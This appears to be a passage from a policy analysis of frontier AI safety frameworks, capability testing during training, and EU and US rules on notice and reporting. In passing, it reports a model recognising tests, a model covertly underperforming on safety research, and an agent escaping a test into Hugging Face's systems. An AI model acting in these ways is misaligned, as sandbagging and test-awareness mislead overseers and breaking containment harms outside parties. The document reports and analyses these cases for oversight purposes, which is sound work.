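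In its public log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that one round of tests in 2024 finished three days after the three-month deadline because staff were still working on elicitation. That October it lengthened the period to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation", and kept the fourfold trigger. The overrun was trivial, but its cause matters because a fixed deadline puts pressure on elicitation, which must be done well for a negative result to be trusted.

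In February 2026 Anthropic replaced both triggers. The old policy, last published as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (Anthropic, 2025), committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. When it announced the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it wanted its decisions to be more transparent and accountable. The company now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months under the February text, a Risk Report on its models as a group.

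The timing of reports therefore depends mostly on the calendar. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) assesses its models as of 15 July. A capability that appeared on 16 July might not have been covered until the next report, months later, unless it called for an interim update. Anthropic revised its approach to such updates in May. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research institute GovAI, argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments nobody will follow, but points out that the new reports still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic has since given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

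Other labs have also moved from compute intervals towards reviews at particular stages of development. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2025).

| Lab | When it tests | What follows at a threshold |
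|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | For periodic Risk Reports, with updates on individual models in between | Stronger safeguards, and a published account of the remaining risk |
| OpenAI | Before releasing a frontier model, and when an agent for staff use alone is a large step up in capability | At "High", safeguards before release; at "Critical", safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind | Regularly, with an "alert threshold" meant to give warning before the next test | A response plan, and a review before release or, for some AI research abilities, before large-scale internal use |
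| Microsoft | During pre-training, after it, before deployment, and then at least every six months | A deeper test, then safeguards; a pause if these cannot reduce the risk enough |

Microsoft's schedule is the most explicit about pre-training. At that stage, its staff use ordinary benchmarks of reasoning, planning and software engineering as early indicators, and run dangerous-capability tests only if those scores rise significantly. OpenAI has since tightened its process. Its *Managing Frontier AI Risk* (November 2026) says that a model now needs a review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

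The frameworks are voluntary, so they cannot create a legal duty to notify a government, but some contain weaker promises to do so. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic was to notify a U.S. government body if a model needed more than the basic level of protection, though the policy set no deadline. Google DeepMind aims to share information with the authorities if a model reaches a threshold and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety.

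For binding duties, labs look to the law, including the EU's code, which has its own trigger points. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document introduced in May, explains how the company's practices fit California's law and the EU code, with the Preparedness Framework still the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). It covers external reporting under the response to critical safety incidents and reports on models in a separate part.

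### A threshold that Anthropic met by expectation

Most capability thresholds concern how a model could help an attacker, but one of Anthropic's covers the speed of AI research. In November 2026, the company said it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to reach this threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace at which AI capabilities improve, so that one year brings as much progress as two would at the baseline rate. Anthropic compares the pace with what it would expect without much help from AI, and also with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI helped much. Automation must plausibly cause a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even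 greater acceleration. The company need only "observe or expect" all this.

Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that its threshold refers to doubling the pace of progress, which is much harder than doubling researchers' output. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose that half of progress used to come from larger training runs and half from better methods. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, tripling the rate of improvement without extra compute takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, and probably more by now, because researchers find the easiest ideas first. A lab's staff could therefore become several times as productive without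 the lab coming near the threshold.

In February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but wrote that ruling this out had become harder and more subjective than it would like. METR (2026) reviewed the company's case that the model posed very little risk of this kind. It agreed with the conclusion, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. METR found that a survey of staff who used the model had too few respondents and answer options that were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed because of evidence that had built up since the model's release, such as METR's own tests.

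By August the question was whether AI had doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up the research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and added that the factor might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

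METR published a broader study the same day, 5 November. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the study, using internal data on released and unreleased models and about 15 interviews. Their main public measure was an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on a single scale. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

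The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if other labs' models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), notes that including unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. With public models alone, one could still explain the data as a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models. The evidence for faster progress is fairly strong, but it is not precise enough to distinguish a factor of 1.9 from 2.1. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

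Outside evaluators may also be unable to publish their evidence. Under the terms described in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that material was missing and whether its findings depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. That concern is real for a public report but much weaker for a confidential report to a government that can keep secrets. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the material.

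Anthropic's statement that it had met the threshold appeared in its S-1, the document a company files with the U.S. securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Zinner traces three versions of the passage. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before. On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, basing this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the technical document that accompanies a model), it had written that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the system card's concerns a single model, while the S-1's concerns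 the direction of the company's research.

The case for acting on expectation is that by the time benchmark results show a faster trend, the research behind it is already done. If the models of 15 July had crossed the threshold, Anthropic's determination came 118 days later. But an expectation is only as reliable as the forecast behind it, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not share. The filing does not say which models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects or by when, so outsiders will not be able to tell later whether the company was right. Anthropic could easily have fixed this by giving a figure for the expected acceleration and a date.

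Reaching the threshold adds work for Anthropic but does not halt development. The company plans to record critical development activity and have AI search the records for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems, an approach it calls "eyes on everything". It also plans security research and systematic tests of its models' alignment. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following them alone. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so a document for investors served as the public notice.

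### What a checkpoint leaves out

Anthropic's threshold depends on a trend across many models. Testing a single model partway through training has different problems, most of which lower the score.

Near the end of pre-training, labs shrink the adjustments that the algorithm makes to the model's weights, and its loss drops faster. A copy saved halfway has not been through this "cooldown", so it performs worse than a model that the lab had meant to finish at that point. Testers can give the copy its own cooldown while the main run continues. Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) that a cooldown lasting roughly 10 to 20% of training can match a conventional schedule. Starting from the day-50 checkpoint, that would occupy all of the illustrative lab's chips for about six to twelve days. Few labs would willingly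 give up that much chip time for a test, though a shorter cooldown would recover part of the lost performance.

The checkpoint has also not been through post-training, which provides most of the practice a hacking agent needs in using tools, following a plan over hundreds of steps and recovering when a command fails. Testers can post-train a copy for a few days, but that cannot replace the sixty days of post-training the finished model will get.

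A checkpoint is easier to test than the finished product in one respect, because the lab has not yet trained it to refuse requests. After that training, labs have to build "helpful-only" versions, which follow instructions without refusing, to measure capabilities that refusals would otherwise hide.

### Prompts, tools and attempts

Weak elicitation can hide a finished model's abilities too. Anthropic recorded in its log that some of its tests in the policy's first year lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, where the model reasons step by step before it answers, and best-of-N sampling, where the model tries several times and the tester keeps the best attempt. The company judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low.

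Test results can depend heavily on how many attempts a model gets. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. Which figure a tester should use depends on how quickly an attacker can tell whether an attempt worked. Someone breaking into a network usually knows at once, but someone following a faulty laboratory procedure may waste weeks before finding out, so one good answer among ten is far less useful to them.

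Test results also depend on how long a model gets to work. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) describes how AISI tested seven models on simulated attacks against a corporate network and an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens per attempt improved results by up to 59%, and the researchers saw no sign of a plateau. Anyone can buy more tokens, so a lab that tests on a small budget underestimates what users could do with the model.

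*AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) tries to express such gains in terms of compute. It surveys techniques that improve a model after its main training, including tools, better prompts and fine-tuning. Most of the techniques improved benchmark scores as much as using five times the training compute would have, and some improved them as much as using more than twenty times would have. They usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The models in the survey are now old, and labs build many of these techniques into their products. But people keep inventing new ones, so a test result can go out of date even if the model's weights don't change.

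Positive test results deserve more trust than negative ones. If a checkpoint breaks into a realistic copy of a company network, the finished model can very probably do so too, and better tools would improve its chances. If a model fails all ten attempts at an attack, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level, even if the testers brought out the model's full ability. If they didn't, the rate could be higher still.

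A reassuring result is even less trustworthy if the model recognises the test or does worse than it can. AISI reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 recognised tests (*How AI Systems Are Becoming Harder to Monitor*, December 2026), and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on some safety research (*Covert Underperformance on Safety Research Tasks*, November 2026).

### How long a serious test takes

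The quickest tests are sets of questions with known answers, which a lab can run on every checkpoint overnight. They measure a model's knowledge of viruses or software flaws, but a model that answers correctly may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon.

Uplift tests are slower. In a test reported in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave volunteers up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. With about ten people in each group, both averages had a margin of 13 points either way. The 38-point difference was too large to be explained by that margin, but a smaller one would have been hard to distinguish from chance.

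A written plan is also much easier to produce than a working culture of cells. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and nearly 7% of the internet-only group completed the core sequence of tasks, which is not a meaningful difference, though the AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. This is the best kind of evidence available on the question, but the trial ran in the summer of 2025 and the results came out the following February, when newer models had replaced the ones tested.

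In the illustrative run, an eight-week trial that began at the end of pre-training would finish on day 156, but it would have tested the model before post-training. If the lab waited for the finished model on day 160, it would get the results on day 216, four days before release and long after its staff had started using the model. Both dates exclude the time needed to recruit volunteers, obtain ethical approval and analyse the data.

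Cyber tests run faster because no human has to take part. If tokens cost an average of $2 per million (an assumed price), one attempt with 100 million tokens costs $200 and ten attempts cost $2,000, which is little for a lab. The main expenses are building a realistic network to attack and measuring how long skilled people take to do the same job. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by experts, 568 hours in total, to get human results for RE-Bench, its test of research engineering. Once a test exists, a lab can reuse it on each new checkpoint until the test becomes too easy for the models.

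Labs deal with these differences in speed by testing in layers. OpenAI, for instance, distinguishes automated tests that it can run often from "deep dives", such as expert studies, that check what the automated results mean. If a rule required serious tests at several points in a training run, labs would in practice run the automated kind for biology. The rule could reasonably require more for cyber.

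### Safety margins

Labs try to compensate for weak tests by setting the threshold for action below the capability level they consider dangerous. Anthropic's original policy called for a test at every fourfold increase in effective compute, with a sixfold safety margin. If a model passed at 10²⁶ FLOP, the tests were supposed to show that the dangerous capability would not appear before 6 × 10²⁶. The next test would come at 4 × 10²⁶. In the illustrative run, training reaches 10²⁶ FLOP on day 10, 4 × 10²⁶ on day 40 and 6 × 10²⁶ on day 60, so a lab that got a bad result at the second test would have about twenty days to act.

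Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that its tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the sixfold compute margin, and that it had no technique that could predict such a margin with confidence. It thought this acceptable for the time being because capabilities were improving smoothly with scale. But its August 2026 Risk Report lists a possible sudden change in relevant capabilities with scale as a limitation of its analysis. Davidson and colleagues also estimated that a new tool can be worth a fivefold or twentyfold increase in compute. If so, one good tool could use up most or all of a sixfold margin without further training.

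Google DeepMind's alert thresholds build the margin into the test score instead, which avoids converting capability into compute. A larger margin misses fewer dangerous models but causes more false alarms. Suppose a score of 70% marks a dangerous model, and random test errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. An alert set at 60% would miss a model exactly at the danger level about 16% of the time. Lowering the alert to 50% would cut this to about 2%, but a model whose true level is only 50% would trigger it half the time.

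If weak elicitation also takes 15 points off every score, the model at the danger level will score 55% on average and fall below the 60% alert in more than two thirds of cases. Repeating the test reduces random error but doesn't correct for poor elicitation, so a margin for mid-run tests has to allow for the missing post-training and tools as well as for noise.

Anthropic has sometimes instead acted when it could not rule out a capability. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against biological and chemical misuse, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. It did this to avoid relying on its increasingly subjective judgement of whether each model had crossed the threshold for AI research.

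This standard discourages poor elicitation because a lab that tests badly will struggle to rule out danger and will have more work to do. If the lab had to act only after proving danger, poor elicitation would spare it that work. The standard also produces more alarms backed by less evidence. On day 100, the lab in the example could truthfully report that it could not rule out a serious hacking capability. That would give a government twenty days' more warning than the test on day 120, but no finding about what the model can do.

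## What does notice before training starts achieve?

A lab can announce a training run without testing anything, because it already knows how much compute it has set aside. The European Union and the United States both adopted reporting requirements that rely on this. The EU requirement is in force. The American one lasted from October 2023 to January 2025, and the Commerce Department never finished the detailed rules.

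### The EU's two-week notice

The AI Act sets extra duties for models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable models of their day. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has systemic risk. Under the current text of the law, on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider (the company that develops the model and puts it on the market) has two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when the model meets the threshold or when the provider learns that it will.

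Notice can be due before training starts, because the deadline can run from when a lab knows that its model will cross the compute threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) says that labs should estimate the total compute for a large run before it starts, since they already allocate compute in advance. If the estimate is above 10²⁵ FLOP, the lab has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it is below, the lab must keep monitoring its compute use for the rest of the model's life. For example, if a lab plans 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training and later decides to add 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the lab must notify within two weeks of that decision.

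The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission has said it will enforce the Act according to this interpretation.

A lab can estimate its compute from the design of the model, using the rule of thumb of six times weights times tokens, or from its hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed and U is the share of that speed the lab achieves. The illustrative run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. If each chip peaks at 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and the lab achieves 40% of that, it needs about 145,000 chips to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. The Commission accepts estimates that are up to 30% too high or too low, which could matter for a run planned just under the threshold but makes no difference to one at a hundred times the threshold.

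The total includes compute used for post-training and for generating private synthetic data, even samples the lab throws away. It excludes compute used to test the model, which is sensible, because otherwise a lab would move closer to the threshold by testing more. It also excludes the compute used to train a larger "parent" model when the new model is trained on the parent's outputs, a technique called distillation. This exclusion is harder to defend, since a small model can gain much of its parent's skill.

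The notice can be very short. The Commission asks in particular for the compute estimate, to two significant figures, and a description of how the lab arrived at it. The lab in the example would write "1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP" and attach a calculation like the one above.

### Contesting the classification

In its notice, a lab can argue that its model should not be classified as posing systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the lab, which usually has to show that the model will not be as capable as the most advanced ones. The European Commission expects the lab to support its argument with whatever it knows about the model's capabilities, including forecast benchmark scores. It also strongly advises the lab to add details such as the number of weights, the training methods and the tools the model will use. The lab can't base its argument on safeguards, because the Commission considers that a dangerous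 model still poses systemic risk even if its safeguards are good.

Contesting the classification doesn't suspend the lab's duties. If the Commission accepts the lab's argument, the duties end when the Commission informs the lab, but the lab must notify again if the facts change substantially. The standard also changes over time, because the Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models. A lab that trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP while its rivals use 10²⁷ has a reasonable case that its model lacks these capabilities.

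Under this procedure, the Commission asks for capability forecasts only from labs that want to show their models are weak. The illustrative lab has almost no chance of convincing it of this, so the lab would send no forecast, although its forecast is the one officials would most want to see.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The lab can ask for a reassessment after six months. If a lab fails to give a required notice, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the lab.

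### The American duty of 2023 and 2024

President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on 30 October 2023. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, powerful "dual-use" models. The initial threshold was 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report them. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), this applied to clusters with a capacity above 10²⁰ operations a second and network links faster than 100 gigabits a second.

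Commerce first collected the information through a compulsory survey sent on 26 January 2024. That September, its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would email the bureau on 15 January, April, July and October to declare any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP that was under way or planned for the next six months. The bureau would reply with questions, and companies would have 30 days to answer. A company that had reported once and had nothing more to declare would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row.

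The questions had to cover current and planned training, and the physical and digital security around it. They also had to cover who owned and held the model's weights, how the company protected them, and the results of any red-teaming, which means deliberate attempts to make a model do harm. The bureau could also ask about other matters of safety or national security. It proposed raising the network speed in the definition of a cluster to 300 gigabits a second and covering biological models in a separate survey.

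Comments closed on 11 October 2024, and the rule went no further. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as neither enacted nor final. President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025. His own order of June 2026 applies much later in a model's life. It sets up a voluntary arrangement in which labs give the government 30 days to examine a new model before other trusted partners get it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

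### What officials would know about the illustrative run

Suppose training in the example starts on 1 June (day 0) and the lab settles on its plan on 1 May. The EU notice is due by 15 May, 17 days before training starts. The American notice is not due until 15 July, because the lab had no plan to declare on 15 April. By 15 July, day 44, pre-training is 44% complete. If the lab had settled on the plan by 15 April, it would have reported the run that day, 47 days before training started.

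Even under the EU rule, notice can come after training starts. If the lab makes its final estimate on 31 May, its notice is due on 14 June, when the run has already used 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, thirteen times the threshold. The deadline therefore depends on when a lab "knows" the size of a run. A lab that reserves 145,000 chips months ahead would struggle to argue that it learned the size only the day before training.

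| | EU notice | American notice and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the run | Compute to two significant figures | Above 10²⁶ FLOP, with details on request |
| Who is responsible | The provider | The company, and whoever owns and holds the weights |
| Security | Not in the notice | Physical and digital protections |
| Forecast capabilities | Only if the lab contests the label | Not a required question |
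| Test results | None yet | None at first, but later answers would include red-teaming |

In either case officials would learn that a very large run exists and who is behind it, and American officials would also learn how the lab protects it. But they would not learn that a dangerous hacking ability will become measurable on day 110, even from a longer form, because on day 0 the lab itself has only a low-confidence forecast. Officials could still ask for that forecast, with an upper estimate, and for the dates on which the lab plans to test. Providing both would take the lab little work, and officials could use the test dates to decide when to ask for results.

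The American system would eventually have collected results too. The lab finds the hacking ability on day 120, which is 29 September. Its next quarterly email is due on 15 October. If the bureau replied the same day, the lab's answers would be due on 14 November, day 166. The government would then learn of the ability 46 days after the lab found it and six days after staff started using the model, but 54 days before release.

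### What officials can do with the time

Good tests take a long time to prepare. Officials who hear about the run on day 0 have 120 days before the lab's own hacking test, enough to build a realistic network for the model to attack or to recruit volunteers for a biology trial. They can also arrange secure access to the model and clear staff to handle secret results. The European Commission encourages "close informal cooperation" with providers during training, and its staff can learn from a notice which labs to call.

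The Bureau of Industry and Security argued more broadly for its proposal, saying the information was vital for ensuring that AI systems can withstand cyberattacks and that foreign adversaries have few opportunities to misuse them. Very early notice helps most with security, because a lab can improve its defences before it has any weights worth stealing.

Notice also makes it harder to train a frontier model in secret. In July 2026, an agent powered by two OpenAI models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). Notice of a planned training run could have given officials a reason to ask beforehand how OpenAI was containing the models,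 though the Commission would still have needed a separate incident report about the break-in.

A compute trigger also barely changes a lab's incentive to test for danger. The lab must give the same notice whether it tests thoroughly or not at all, and it has no bad news to hide at that point.

All this assumes that labs report honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check that a lab has disclosed all its runs or stated their compute correctly. The American duty to report clusters would have been a partial check. The illustrative lab's chips have a combined peak of 2.9 × 10²⁰ operations a second, well above the reporting threshold. If a data centre of that size appeared in the register and nobody declared a run, officials would know whom to question. The EU does not pair its notice with a duty to report clusters,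 and labs can also split or relabel runs to stay under a threshold.

### Compute as a stand-in for capability

The most common objection is that compute is a poor measure of danger. The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability, but uses it because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one figure that labs can estimate fairly easily. Labs can make that estimate before training, when there is no model to test.

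A fixed threshold also becomes outdated in two ways. If better methods halve the compute needed to reach a given level of ability every year, a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2024 would take 2.5 × 10²⁴ in 2026. It would then fall below the threshold, although it could do just as much harm. Meanwhile, as the most advanced models use more compute, the register fills with models that are no longer remarkable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶, with periodic reviews. Raising it makes sense if the aim is to find the most advanced models, which is how the Act defines its target, but the threshold should fall over time if the aim is to find every model that could help a novice build a weapon.

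The best reply is that compute is used only to determine who must send a short notice. If the threshold covers a harmless model, the developer files a few pages of paperwork and may end up in a dispute over the model's label. Missing a dangerous model is more serious. Officials are supposed to prevent that by designating smaller models, but they can do so only if they learn about the model in some other way.

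Models also gain much of their ability after pre-training. The EU's compute count includes the provider's own post-training but is much less strict about post-training by other companies. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. If the illustrative lab published its weights, another firm could use 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train the model to hack, thirty times the threshold for a new model, without having to give notice.

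The thresholds also don't count inference, the compute a finished model uses to answer questions or carry out tasks. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that neither the EU rules nor the former American rules address it. The paper cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who list four ways to reach frontier capabilities below a training threshold: using more inference, fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and enlarging a model that is already trained. AISI's finding that simulated cyberattacks went further with ten times as many tokens shows why inference matters. A day-0 notice can't fully cover it, because customers decide after release how many tokens to buy. This is a good reason to require later reports as well, but it doesn't make the early notice useless.

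### Secrecy, cost and legal authority

Competitors could use the size and start date of a lab's next training run to estimate how good its next model will be and roughly when it will arrive. The bureau called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive" and promised to treat it as confidential under the Defense Production Act. The EU also has confidentiality rules, but the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, and an entry that appears during training could reveal a product before its launch. Article 52 lets the Commission protect trade secrets in the list, so the Commission could hold back an entry until the model is released.

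Leaked security answers would do more harm than a leaked compute figure, because a file describing how every leading lab guards its weights would be extremely useful to a thief. The Congressional Research Service raises a similar worry about the 2026 order, which would also concentrate model details in federal systems. Officials could reduce the risk by inspecting security plans at the lab instead of keeping copies. The EU's notice avoids most of this problem because it asks for so little information.

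The work involved in the notice itself is a weak reason to oppose it. In the Federal Register, the bureau estimated that the work would take all the companies together 5,000 hours a year, and thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds. If there were five, each would spend 1,000 hours, about half of one person's working year. In a Q&A, the European Commission puts the cost of training a model at the EU threshold at tens of millions of euros, and the American threshold was ten times higher. Labs have more reason to resist the label that follows an EU notice. From the moment the model passes 10²⁵ FLOP, on day 1 of the illustrative run, the Commission expects continuous risk assessment and adequate cybersecurity, and the EU Code of Practice adds tests during development.

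In the United States, the legal basis was disputed. The Defense Production Act lets the President demand information for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. The bureau argued that makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and security software increasingly rely on AI, so the government needs to know which models are coming and whether they are reliable. Critics replied that a law about defence production is a strained basis for supervising the safety of commercial products. The bureau has a reasonable argument under the Act's text for a survey, but a permanent quarterly system is harder to justify as "industry studies". Trump's revocation made the question moot and showed how easily a new president can cancel such a duty.

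The EU's duty to give notice is statutory, but the Act exempts research and prototype models. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, argues that this exemption makes it unclear whether the Act covers unreleased models, including the ones behind the Hugging Face break-in. The Commission counts a model's life from the start of its large pre-training run, which works well enough for a model the lab intends to sell. But a lab that trains a model purely for its own research could plausibly say that it owes no notice. The Commission narrows this gap by treating some internal use as placing a model on the market, for instance when the use is essential to a service for customers.

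### The EU's experience since August 2025

The duty took effect on 2 August 2025. Labs that were already training or planning a large model had two weeks to notify the Commission, which could not fine anyone for the first year. The Commission reports in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that its AI Office, which enforces these rules, had received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them. The Commission doesn't give the number of notices, how early they arrived or whether any lab contested its label, so outsiders can't judge whether the notices came before training.

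The number of models above the threshold gives a rough idea of the scale. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) reports that in April 2025 there were about 30 publicly available models above 10²⁵ FLOP and two above 10²⁶. According to the paper, such counts don't translate directly into the number of models the Act covers. For example, some of the models may not be on sale in the EU. A count of released models also leaves out those still in training, which are the ones early notice is for.

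On 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to fine, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. The Office therefore had some idea which companies were in that group, though it could have learned this as easily from public sources as from notices. Mätzler describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

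Providers have complied unevenly with a related duty to publish a summary of their training data. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries and judged that another 20 models lacked one. Researchers could count them because the summaries are public. Nobody outside the Commission can count the notices, which is a good argument for publishing at least their number each year.

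Officials also need time to act on what they receive. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 in its compliance team and 38 in its safety team. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. If the safety team's 38 members worked only on the 30 or so models of April 2025, each model would get little more than one person.

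## Should labs report at set points during training?

A notice on day 0 contains no test results, and the hacking ability in the illustrative run cannot be measured until day 110. To get later information to officials, a rule can set points during training, such as each time training compute quadruples or the end of every quarter. It can require labs to test the model at those points, report the results to the government, or both. A lab that only has to test can discover a dangerous capability during training and keep the result to itself until release. Under a reporting duty alone, it can run no tests and file an empty report on time. The EU relies mainly on a duty to test, while California has a duty to report.

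### The EU's trigger points

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake et al., 2025) requires signatories to run light tests at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. These tests can be automated and needn't meet the code's standards for full evaluations. The lab chooses the trigger points and must justify them, and it can define them by time, training compute, stage of development, who has access to the model, how much compute the model uses to answer, or what tools it has. Depending on the results, the lab then tests more thoroughly or carries out a full risk assessment. It must complete a full risk assessment before release whatever the results.

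The code also requires the lab to define measurable tiers of danger for each main risk, based on capabilities, and to forecast when it will have a model above the highest tier its existing models have reached. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the lab must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. For example, a lab might give a 20% chance that by December it will have a model able to attack a defended company network unaided, and a 60% chance by the following June. Cyber capabilities have recently advanced faster than the published trends, so an official planning for the bad case should pay most attention to the early end of the range.

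The trigger points and the forecast go into the lab's safety framework. The lab must approve the framework within four weeks of its Article 52 notice, and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The illustrative lab gave notice on 15 May, so it must approve the framework by 12 June. The AI Office should have the copy about a week later, on day 18.

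| What the AI Office gets | Main contents | When, in the illustrative run |
|---|---|---|
| Article 52 notice | Planned training compute | 17 days before training |
| Safety framework | Trigger points, risk tiers and forecast dates | By day 18 |
| Results of light tests | Scores and methods | Only if the Office asks |
| Model Report | All test results relevant to the main risks | Day 220, or about day 241 with an extension |

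Before release, the AI Office automatically learns when the lab plans to test and when it expects trouble, but not the test results. If the Office believes the lab is acting in good faith, the extension lets the lab send an interim report, with its reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and gives it up to 15 business days to deliver the rest. The full results of the day-120 test could therefore arrive 121 days later.

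The Office might find out earlier in less direct ways. The lab has to keep its framework up to date, and a finding that the model has reached a new tier would make the forecast obsolete. The Office would get the correction within five business days after the lab approves it, but the code sets no fixed deadline for that approval. The lab also has to update its report on its most capable released model at least every six months, with some exceptions, and describe in general terms how more advanced models may differ. Serious incidents have much shorter reporting deadlines.

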